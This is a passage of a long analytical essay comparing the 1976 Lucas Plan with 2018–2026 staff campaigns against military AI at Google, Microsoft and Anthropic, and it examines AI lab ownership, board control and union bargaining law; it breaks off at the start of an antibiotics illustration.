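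| Technology Networks, early 1980s | The council's enterprise board | Greater London Council | Prototypes, services and at least one co-operative | No reliable total | Government abolished the council in 1986 |
| GKN Florence, from 2021 | Workers and researchers | Italian state, Tuscany, then small investors and a bank | No confirmed production | 24 planned in the first year | Workers left the plant in 2026; cooperative continues |

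None of the employers in these cases agreed to switch to the workers' products. The people in London and Florence got further because they stopped needing the employer's consent. London had a public funder, and the Florence workers have a separate firm that can borrow money, rent a building and choose what to make.

Both solutions had drawbacks. A public funder can disappear, as London's did, or can set up a body that never starts work, as Tuscany's did. A new firm lacks the old one's machinery and customers, and most of its staff. A small bicycle maker could also easily fall into the self-exploitation that had put the Lucas stewards off co-operatives.

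Premises also mattered, but occupying a building did not give workers the right to produce in it. The occupation in Florence gave the workers bargaining power because QF could not complete its settlement while they were inside. They exchanged that power for a promise of back pay, but the occupation never got them the factory.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially as three of them are British and happened within about ten years. They are also famous, which may make the method look worse than it is, because few historians or campaigners would have noticed if a company quietly accepted a good idea from its staff.

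### The fiftieth anniversary

The Lucas Plan's admirers met in Manchester on 21 November 2026 to discuss what to do with it now. Brian Salisbury and Phil Asquith, the surviving active members of the combine, had invited people to help write "a new alternative plan for Britain's future". INDEP published their appeal in late September in an announcement, *Lucas Plan 50th Anniversary Celebration* (2026). It also praised the GKN workers, describing them as occupying their factory and making cargo bikes and solar panels. By then the workers had decided to leave and had postponed the panels.

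The conference had sessions on food, care, housing, energy, arms conversion and AI. Most of the examples were local projects, such as farms supported by their customers, rather than plans for large companies.

In *This could be our moment!* (2026), Dave King, one of the organisers, writes that he does not want to celebrate another of the left's "glorious defeats". He wants a national network for socially useful production, in which small local projects would gradually supply basic needs and make people less dependent on the industrial market. But he also attributes the Lucas Plan to a skilled and well-organised working class, and argues that employers have since used digital technology to weaken that class. If he is right, workers inside a large company would now find it harder to repeat what the stewards did, which may be one reason his network does not depend on such a company.

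Smith is less concerned with a particular organisation. He accepts that the plan failed in its immediate aims but thinks it "short-sighted" to stop there, because it brought trade unionists together with environmentalists, peace campaigners and community groups. These alliances helped to produce the Technology Networks, which is some evidence for his view. In his earlier research on the Networks, he was more cautious. He concluded that workshops need wider political and economic change behind them, and that without it established institutions will adopt a weaker version of their ideas.

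In Renew Extra Weekly's report on the conference, *The Lucas Plan 50 years on* (2026), Elliott says the plan's call to move public money from weapons to social needs is still relevant but has become much harder to achieve. In the 1970s the public and private sectors were almost equal in size, and the government was trying to spend less on defence. Britain has since privatised much of its public sector and is now raising defence spending.

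Elliott attributes the plan's defeat to the company's refusal to give up its right to manage, and he expects the outcome of any new attempt to depend on who has economic and political power. The Florence case supports him. The workers there had product ideas and drew tens of thousands of people to their demonstrations, but after five years they were still looking for much of the money they needed.

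## Staff campaigns against military AI, 2018 to 2026

Technology workers have campaigned against military uses of AI since at least 2018. In almost all of these campaigns, staff asked their employer to drop a military contract or to promise never to take one. Most of the campaigners were well paid. They were not trying to save their own jobs, which had been the Lucas stewards' first priority.

### Project Maven

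In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. When word spread inside the company early in 2018, staff wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Thousands of employees signed the letter and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

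The contract was small by Google's standards, so leaving cost the company little. But within days Google also published AI principles that included a list of "Applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year.

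After Google withdrew from Maven, the American data-analysis company Palantir and other contractors continued the work. The staff had asked only that Google stay out of the business of war, so they succeeded by their own standard, but the Pentagon still got its software.

### The dropped pledge

On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after the pledge, Google announced new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that builds Google's Gemini models, co-wrote the announcement. Turner, who was a research scientist at the lab, says that Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 never to use its AI for military purposes.

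Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. The company would now consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. He later told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner objects that companies commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them when the benefits look tempting. Hassabis's argument also does not fully justify the change, because the old list had ruled out only weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, and Google could already sell other things to the armed forces of democratic countries.

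Staff could do little about the change because Google had issued the pledge as its own policy, with no other party to it. The agreement Lucas signed in February 1979 was weak on new products, but the company had made it with the unions in front of a minister and could not quietly rewrite it alone.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Staff at Microsoft meanwhile campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military. They called their group No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and wanted the company to end all such contracts. They circulated a petition, held a vigil and interrupted company events, including Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025. Microsoft dismissed several of those involved. In May it said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

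In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed more staff. On 25 September Smith said a new review had found evidence to support parts of the report. Microsoft had therefore cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

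The staff's part in this is hard to judge. Smith credited the *Guardian*, and Microsoft had resisted the campaign for more than a year before the newspaper's report. But the campaigners had made the contracts a public issue, and the reporters relied partly on leaked company documents. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. According to the *Guardian*, the intelligence unit planned to move its archive to Amazon. If it did, this would be another refusal that changed the supplier more than the work.

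### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the most prominent dispute of 2026, the refusal came from the management of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Pentagon contract ruled out using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The technology newsletter Platformer noted during the dispute that Anthropic was the only AI contractor with models running on classified networks. On 9 January a Pentagon memo gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use".

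The word "lawful" offers less protection than it seems to. Turner points out that legislators did not write surveillance law with AI in mind, so a government may legally use AI to analyse its citizens' data on a very large scale. He thinks the term would also allow autonomous weapons.

In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday the 27th to drop its two limits. The government threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and, according to Platformer, to use a wartime production law to force it to comply. On Thursday Anthropic indicated that it would keep the limits. The next day OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and said the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

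The Pentagon then carried out the first threat by telling the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months (Fortune, 2026). Turner writes that Hegseth initially wanted contractors to stop using Claude altogether, but later backed down and limited the order to their military contracts. Turner thinks the threat had already made other business customers nervous by then. Anthropic went to court in March and was still challenging the designation in early May.

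Even a company that wins such limits may find them hard to enforce. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the Pentagon seems to have made many of its AI deals outside the standard rules for federal contracts, which supply default clauses and a way to settle disputes. Without those rules, the only safeguards are the ones the two sides negotiate, so a vaguely worded limit may offer very little protection.

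Anthropic's refusal carried more weight than a petition because its management could withhold the product. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, drafted a court brief in which AI professionals argued that the company's concerns were legitimate. Several leading researchers at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed it, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Microsoft filed its own brief as a company. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos urging Google to file one too, but it did not.

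### Google's classified-use deal

Turner had started by campaigning about immigration enforcement. In January 2026 US federal agents shot dead two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the immigration agencies involved. He decided against the usual petition to top management because Google had already ignored a large one. He also doubted that it would care if a hundred engineers resigned. Dean would be much harder to replace because he was one of the leaders of the Gemini project. He had also signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

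When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner began trying to stop Google from signing a similar deal. He posted a message on an internal channel calling on the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then approached them privately about a petition asking Dean to act. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. Several senior employees also told Turner they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

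Turner also sought outside help, with about as little success as the Lucas stewards had with their circular. At a conference in Paris he approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association he chairs, and its director announced a poll of members. According to Turner, neither the poll nor the statement appeared.

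The court brief had some effect on the Pentagon. The *New York Times* reported on 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. Google employees' signatures on the brief added to their worry that the company might back out again. The 2018 protest over one small contract was therefore still damaging Google's standing as a military supplier eight years later.

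But the damage did not prevent a deal. Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders would never accept "all lawful use", but in late April the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) counted seven AI companies with such agreements.

More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Turner, one of the signatories, learned of the deal from a group chat at 11.45 p.m. He wrote publicly that Google had accepted having no veto over how the government used its models. The contract says the AI "should not" be used for certain purposes, but he considers this wording non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's.

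Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider defended the agreement, telling the *New York Times* that the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI firms. She added that Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". If Turner is right about the contract, Google cannot enforce this view. The letter's organisers, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, said "Maven is not over" and promised to continue campaigning until the company drew enforceable lines.

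Current and former employees told *Fortune* that staff had lost leverage since 2018 because of cost-cutting, layoffs and the industry's heavy spending on AI. This is probably part of the explanation, but management's position had also changed because the Pentagon had just shown what it would do to a company that refused, and Google's main competitors had accepted similar terms. The new letter had six hundred signatures and the 2018 Maven letter had thousands, but the totals are hard to compare because the Maven letter circulated for weeks, while Turner's account suggests that staff organised this one in a hurry.

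Google's management could still refuse some military work. The company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Turner welcomed this but doubted that such a review could do much about the classified deal. A reviewer can object to a contract that is plainly for weapons, but Google may never learn how its models are used under a contract that allows any lawful purpose.

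Turner left the company because of the deal. Dean left in August, when Hassabis also gave up the chief executive's title to become chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) connects the upheaval to problems at the lab. Turner was pleased that Dean had gone, because he thought the 2018 pledge required it, but acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon.

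### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some of the lab's London staff were trying a slower method, forming a union. Their effort began when Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). It led to a formal request in May 2026, about a week after the Pentagon deal.

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that 98% had voted to seek recognition, but only CWU members at DeepMind took part. Union members can usually be expected to want their employer to recognise their union, so the result gives little idea of what other staff thought. Several headlines, including Semafor's, gave the impression that the whole UK staff had voted to unionise. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was correct in that the general staff had not voted.

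On 5 May the staff asked management to recognise two unions, the CWU and Unite, for about 1,000 people at the London office. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that they wanted the Israeli and American militaries to stop using Google's AI. Project Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel, had been a grievance for longer than the Pentagon deal. The staff also wanted Google to restore its old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the wider campaign would include protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

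British law gave Google ten working days to agree, refuse or offer talks. It refused on 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) explains that this response opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union. A law in force since April had made this easier by lowering some of the thresholds.

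Google described the request it was refusing as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but none of the staff's published demands concerned these matters. The company has since argued that a recognised union could negotiate only on such matters, not on which contracts Google takes.

The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) welcomed the offer of talks and predicted a ballot of all staff within months. By November the union was much less hopeful. John Chadfield, its national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the matter to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesman, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees on both sides.

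Both accounts may be accurate. Google could follow every step of the recognition procedure without sending anyone who had authority over its military contracts, the subject the staff wanted to discuss. Similarly, in 1976 Lucas management referred the stewards' plan for the whole company to routine meetings at each site.

On 12 November, nearly six months after Google's refusal, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. They had applied to the committee about Google at least once before, as its *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application involving Google UK Limited. Also on 12 November, the organisers emailed all UK staff, urging them to vote and calling for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed" and a union that could bargain for them. The organisers also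 hoped that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain would follow their example.

Earlier in November, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). But a new law had given unions a right of entry, and letting recruiters in does not commit a company to bargain with the union.

At the start of December the ballot had not yet taken place. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) writes that the union would represent 1,200 staff, somewhat more than earlier reports said. She writes that the union will win if more people vote yes than no, though the organisers hope that over half the staff will vote. A high turnout would strengthen their position later, because Google could easily dismiss the wishes of a union that a small minority had voted in.

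Steinhorn spoke to two of the employees behind the drive. They opposed the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, and one was also worried about authoritarian governments, including that of the United States. They took some inspiration from Serbia's student protest movement, which avoided having a recognisable leader. There is no sign that they had the Lucas Plan in mind.

### The demands beside the Lucas Plan

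| DeepMind staff, 2026 | Kind of demand | Nearest equivalent at Lucas Aerospace |
|---|---|---|
| End Israeli and American military use of Google's AI | Refusal | None: the stewards welcomed defence cuts but expected Lucas to stay in aerospace |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | Refusal | None |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | Refusal | "Blacking", which members did collectively |
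| Create an independent ethics body | Outside oversight | None: the stewards wanted to bargain over the company's plans themselves |
| Give staff a say in how AI is developed and deployed | Consultation or bargaining | Workers would propose products and help to run the plants |
| No list of alternative products | – | About 150 civil products, with proposals for training and teamwork |

The DeepMind staff go further than the stewards did on military work, because they want military use to stop. However, they have not proposed anything for the lab to make instead.

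AI lab staff had less need than the Lucas workers to propose alternative products. Lucas was short of orders, so its workers had to find new work for the company or lose their jobs. Gemini already has many civil users, and Google's researchers would still have plenty to do if the company gave up every military contract. Refusal is therefore a sensible demand for staff who object mainly to certain customers. It is less adequate for those who want a say in how AI develops, because they will eventually have to tell management what they would prefer to build.

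### Turner's counter-proposal

No campaign from Maven onwards is known to have produced a worked-out plan for what an AI company should make instead. The most detailed alternative of any kind is a 25-page document that Turner took leave to write in March 2026, while he was trying to stop Google's deal. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on it. He later published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), a version for any company that sells AI and cloud services.

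The framework would let a company keep selling AI to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, subject to two standards. The first requires human control whenever a system selects and attacks targets. An identifiable person would have to form an independent judgement about each attack. A system that recommended targets too quickly for anyone to assess them would fail, even if an officer nominally approved each one. The standard does not apply to automatic defences against incoming missiles, or to logistics and planning.

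The second standard forbids "untargeted profiling", in which an agency feeds large amounts of data into an AI system to find people who look suspicious. An agency could use AI to study a particular person only if it already had specific facts about that person. This would apply to data bought from commercial brokers and to data the government had collected itself. The standard makes exceptions for statistical research and for some work in war zones.

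Turner also tried to make the standards hard to evade. The company would keep sensitive applications on its own cloud, where it could monitor them and suspend the service. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", it would have to show the company the legal reasoning behind each intended use. A seven-member review body would examine sensitive contracts before anyone signed them, normally within ten working days. It would have four members from AI research, two from the department that sells to governments, and one independent expert.

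The review body could not block a contract, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive had overridden its findings. Management could abolish the body only after giving 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner designed this last rule so that management could not drop the body as quietly as Google had dropped its 2018 pledge.

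On 1 April Turner sent the document directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him on to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said a response would take months. Google signed its deal before the end of April. Turner never received an assessment, though he accepts there may have been a legitimate reason. This is Turner's account alone. If it is accurate, he got a polite hearing from people who could not decide anything, as the Lucas stewards did.

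His proposal resembles a contract lawyer's draft more than the Lucas Plan. It sets terms for selling a product the company already makes, and one employee wrote it without a vote by his colleagues. It also leaves the final decision with management and relies on the embarrassment an annual report would cause. That would work only if staff who read about an override were willing and able to act on it.

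Some staff also doubt that redirection would be enough. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned from DeepMind in October over its military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a letter in which she called it a "fantasy" that the general-purpose AI that companies were racing to build would be used to help decarbonise the grid.

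### Holtwell's proposal for a Lucas Plan in technology

*Bringing Back The Lucas Plan* (Holtwell, 2018) suggested a Lucas Plan for technology companies before any of these campaigns had reached a result. It appeared in the Marxist magazine *Notes from Below* on 30 March 2018, a few months before Google left Maven. Holtwell's main concern was social media, which he thought companies designed to hold people's attention at the expense of their well-being. He argued that the people who build technology could design it differently if they controlled the decisions, and cited Lucas as evidence that technical workers have the necessary skills.

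He feared that giving control to the programmers alone would merely replace management with a "tech worker aristocracy". Programmers earn high salaries, often own shares in their employer and can easily change jobs. The industry also depends on content moderators, warehouse staff, drivers and canteen workers, who earn far less. He thought a new plan should therefore include both groups and improve their working conditions as well as the products. His concern applies to the DeepMind drive, which WIRED says would cover staff in product-focused roles.

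Holtwell proposed two ways for workers to gain control. The moderate way was to put worker representatives on company boards, as many European countries already do, and to extend the boards' role to deciding what to make and how to design it. The more radical way was to build enough strength in the workplace to overrule managers directly. His model was the dockworkers of the American west coast, whose union at times controlled hiring and could stop work that endangered health or safety. He expected most workplaces to need some of both.

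He did not suggest how staff should draw up the plan itself. His essay has no equivalent of the combine's questionnaire or its inventory of machines, and he names no products. His one example from a technology company is a Facebook programmer who refuses to make a button red because it would do users no good, and whose colleagues back the decision. This is also a refusal, though more ambitious than a protest against a weapons contract because it concerns an ordinary design choice.

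One DeepMind researcher has suggested something close to Holtwell's moderate route, without mentioning him. The researcher told Nolan in May that staff could regain leverage through a seat in ethics or deployment reviews, "or even on the Alphabet board" (Alphabet is Google's parent company). Turner is sceptical of seats at the table. He writes that Hassabis had one, and the Pentagon deal still contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. But Hassabis was an executive employed by Google. A director elected by staff would answer to them and could at least tell the board what they wanted, even if outvoted every time.

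## Who owns AI labs and who decides what they build

In practice, a staff plan needs the approval of management, which hires the researchers, allocates the computers and signs the contracts. But managers answer to a board of directors, and whoever elects the directors can replace managers for accepting or refusing a plan. At Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a few people choose most or all of the board. Staff own shares but have almost no say in that choice.

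### Voting control at three labs

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has three classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the stock but has 58.9% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of all votes, enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote on their own. Alphabet (2026) nominated ten directors for election at its June shareholder meeting. The nominees included Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, but no representative of the staff.

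Other shareholders have tried to change the voting rules. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by the investor network PRI, contains a proposal for one vote per share that the board could phase in over seven years. A proposal for equal votes won about 31% of the vote in June 2026. Most outside shareholders probably supported it, but it failed because the founders, Page and Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Resolutions on the board's oversight of AI, which appear in Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), failed at the same meeting. If staff took a plan to Alphabet's shareholders, Page and Brin would decide the vote.

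OpenAI has no controlling founder. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and reorganised in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% and Microsoft 27%, but that only the Foundation appoints the board. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the company as "technically" under the non-profit's control. The qualifier was reasonable, because nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, so staff who appealed to the Foundation against the company's directors would mostly have been appealing to those same directors.

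Anthropic has the most complicated structure, which it described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document it had to file before selling shares to the public in November. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote.

The founders' power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they each have about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Their special share lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the arrangement for 90 days. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the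 IPO*. Before the offering, outside investors elected one director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders' special share now decides that seat too.

The trust is meant to be the check on all this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. The chair runs a global health charity, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to head the US central bank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. Staff could try to persuade the trustees to appoint different directors, but the trustees could not order the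 company to build anything.

Anthropic created a special class of shares for its employees, Class E. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that staff would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. In its filing, the company restricted the shares' voting rights to "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This gives Anthropic's staff more power than Google's, but they can use it only in agreement with the founders, and doing so would weaken the one body that the founders do not control.

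| Company | Who chooses the board | What staff shares add |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding a majority of votes | The staff share plan uses Class C, which has no votes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No power to appoint directors |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors; the founders' share decides the other three | Ordinary shares have a minority of the general vote; Class E votes on limited matters |

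### What public benefit status allows

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so the law clearly permits their directors to accept a plan that would do some good but reduce profit somewhat. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Twitter's directors could hardly have refused such a high offer, even if they had thought Musk would be bad for public debate. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have been required to consider more than the price.

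However, this permission is much weaker than a duty. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors have wide leeway to decide what that means. They could honestly conclude that training a better general model does more for humanity than any project the staff propose. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

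Delaware law gives staff a possible way to challenge the directors. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the balancing duty if together they own 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At November's offer price, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough, and a small group of employees could easily own that many. But a suit would probably fail, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve.

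### Staff as shareholders

Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. Steinhorn traces the practice to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s and gives it as one reason unions are rare in the industry. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other industries.

Shares give staff a reason to want what the owners want. A researcher with $2 million of stock in her employer, for example, loses $20,000 if the company turns down a contract and its share price falls by 1%. She may still think the refusal was right, but it costs her money in a way that it never cost a Lucas machinist on a weekly wage. Companies also usually hand over shares in stages, so someone who resigns in protest may give up several years' worth.

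An employee who has already sold enough shares, however, can afford to lose her job, while most of the Lucas stewards could not. Shares therefore probably discourage collective action over a company's direction more than they discourage individual resignations.

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023. On the 17th, the non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman was back within five days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. The staff acted without a union and had no vote on who ran the company.

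Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the board's decision had put that sale in doubt. Many employees also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and the letter they signed doesn't show which motive mattered most. But their financial interest and their loyalty both favored Altman's return, which the main investors also wanted.

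OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis shows that legal control of a lab means little if nearly all its staff threaten to leave. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if staff proposed their own plan for the lab's work. Microsoft had the money and computers to employ the whole company, and had promised to match their pay. No rival would have the same reason to hire 770 people who were leaving because they wanted their lab to spend less on a profitable product.

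### What a union can bargain over

A recognised union can require an employer to negotiate only on certain subjects, known as the scope of bargaining. In Britain, if the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, those subjects are pay (excluding pensions), hours and holidays. DeepMind has reportedly argued that its staff could not bargain over contracts and technologies, and this is a fair account of what the law can force it to do. But an employer and a union can agree to bargain over more subjects, so the law does not prevent Google from discussing its military work.

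British law protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as terms of work, so a strike aimed purely at the Pentagon contract would be legally risky. A strike over the demand to let individuals refuse projects would be less risky, because that demand concerns what the company may require of its employees.

American law covers more subjects but also excludes company strategy. Employers must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". A union may raise other subjects, but under a 1958 Supreme Court decision it cannot insist on them to the point of deadlock. In 1981 the court ruled in *First National Maintenance* that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, although it must bargain over the effects on staff. The judges drew on an earlier opinion that decisions about investing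 capital and the basic scope of a business lie "at the core of entrepreneurial control". Reassigning a lab's computers from one field to another would almost certainly be such a decision.

Under another American rule, researchers who gained real authority over what a lab builds might lose their legal right to bargain collectively. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University had so much say over its academic policy that they counted as managers, who do not have that right.

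German workers can influence company decisions even on matters outside the scope of bargaining. Under a law passed in 1976, the year of the Lucas Plan, staff elect half the members of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany. This board appoints the top managers and must approve certain major decisions. Shareholders can outvote staff because they can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair has a second vote to break ties. Still, a staff plan would reach the people who appoint the managers, and staff representatives would see the figures on which management based its answer.

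Britain came close to adopting a similar rule. In January 1977 a government committee under the historian Alan Bullock proposed equal numbers of worker and shareholder directors in large companies. Employers fought the idea, many unions disliked it, and Labour lost office without passing a law. None of the three American labs has a German subsidiary large enough for the German rule to apply to the lab's main board. DeepMind staff would need Page and Brin's agreement to get a seat on Alphabet's board.

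### The state as customer

Lucas Aerospace depended on the state for most of its sales, so ministers had influence over the company, but they never used it, even while planning defence cuts. AI labs get most of their money from other sources. Anthropic's offering and a private share sale alongside it raised about $107 billion, and the underwriters' purchases of extra shares brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Buyers in the private sale included Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, all of which already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million, while the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also seeks money from private investors, and an analyst told O'Brien that the company had few other places to find the capital it needs.

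An AI lab can therefore afford to lose a military contract more easily than Lucas could. For the same reason, a government that wanted more civil AI would have to place enormous orders to gain as much influence over a lab as British ministers had over Lucas.

Governments have other powers, and in 2026 the American government used them to demand fewer limits on military work. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling gives other companies some protection if they refuse such demands, but no government is offering to pay them to do civil work instead.

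### Who should decide

Owners have the simplest claim to decide what a lab builds. They supply the capital and lose it if a product fails, so they have a reason to choose carefully. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what can go wrong when the people who decide don't bear the financial losses. Unilever bought the company but left its social mission to an independent board. After Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. A critic told Fortune that the board's members could do "whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

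The argument that investors should decide what a company builds because they risk their money is weaker at the AI labs than at an ordinary company, since most of the labs' investors do not decide either. In its filing, Anthropic told buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The founders of Alphabet and Anthropic have far more power than their own investment would give them. The main defence of that power is that the founders know the technology and can resist pressure for quick profits, but long-serving researchers could say the same about themselves.

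Staff have a strong claim to a right of conscience. Since 1967, British law has allowed doctors and nurses to refuse to take part in abortions, except in emergencies, and patients can still have them because other staff are willing. A researcher who refuses to work on targeting software likewise leaves her employer free to find somebody else. She only needs to argue that nobody should force her to help with what she believes is wrong, which doesn't require her to know better than the public. The DeepMind organisers want the right to refuse work that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people.

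A staff veto over a whole contract needs a stronger justification. About 1,200 people at the London office would decide for everyone else, and nobody outside the company elected them. They also earn far more than most people and might have unusual views about what society needs.

Elected governments can answer that voters chose them to make decisions about defence. This is a good argument against letting any company set a country's military policy, but it doesn't mean a company must supply whatever the armed forces may lawfully use. Governments normally buy from willing sellers, and a legislature that wants to compel a sale can pass a law. In Anthropic's case, officials tried to use procurement rules to punish a refusal, and a court ruled against them. American military use of AI may also affect people in London and Gaza, who have no vote in American elections.

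It is harder for staff to justify redirecting work than refusing it, because redirecting it commits other people's money. The Lucas stewards could argue that the public was already paying for much of what they made. Employees of a privately funded lab would need to persuade its owners to pay for the new work or find someone else who would.

### An illustration: 5% of a lab's computers for antibiotics

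Suppose staff at a lab the size of Anthropic propose using 5% of its computing to search for new antibiotics. Bacteria are becoming resistant to existing drugs, and AI can help pick out promising molecules for laboratory tests. The market serves this need badly because doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve, so its maker sells very little of it.

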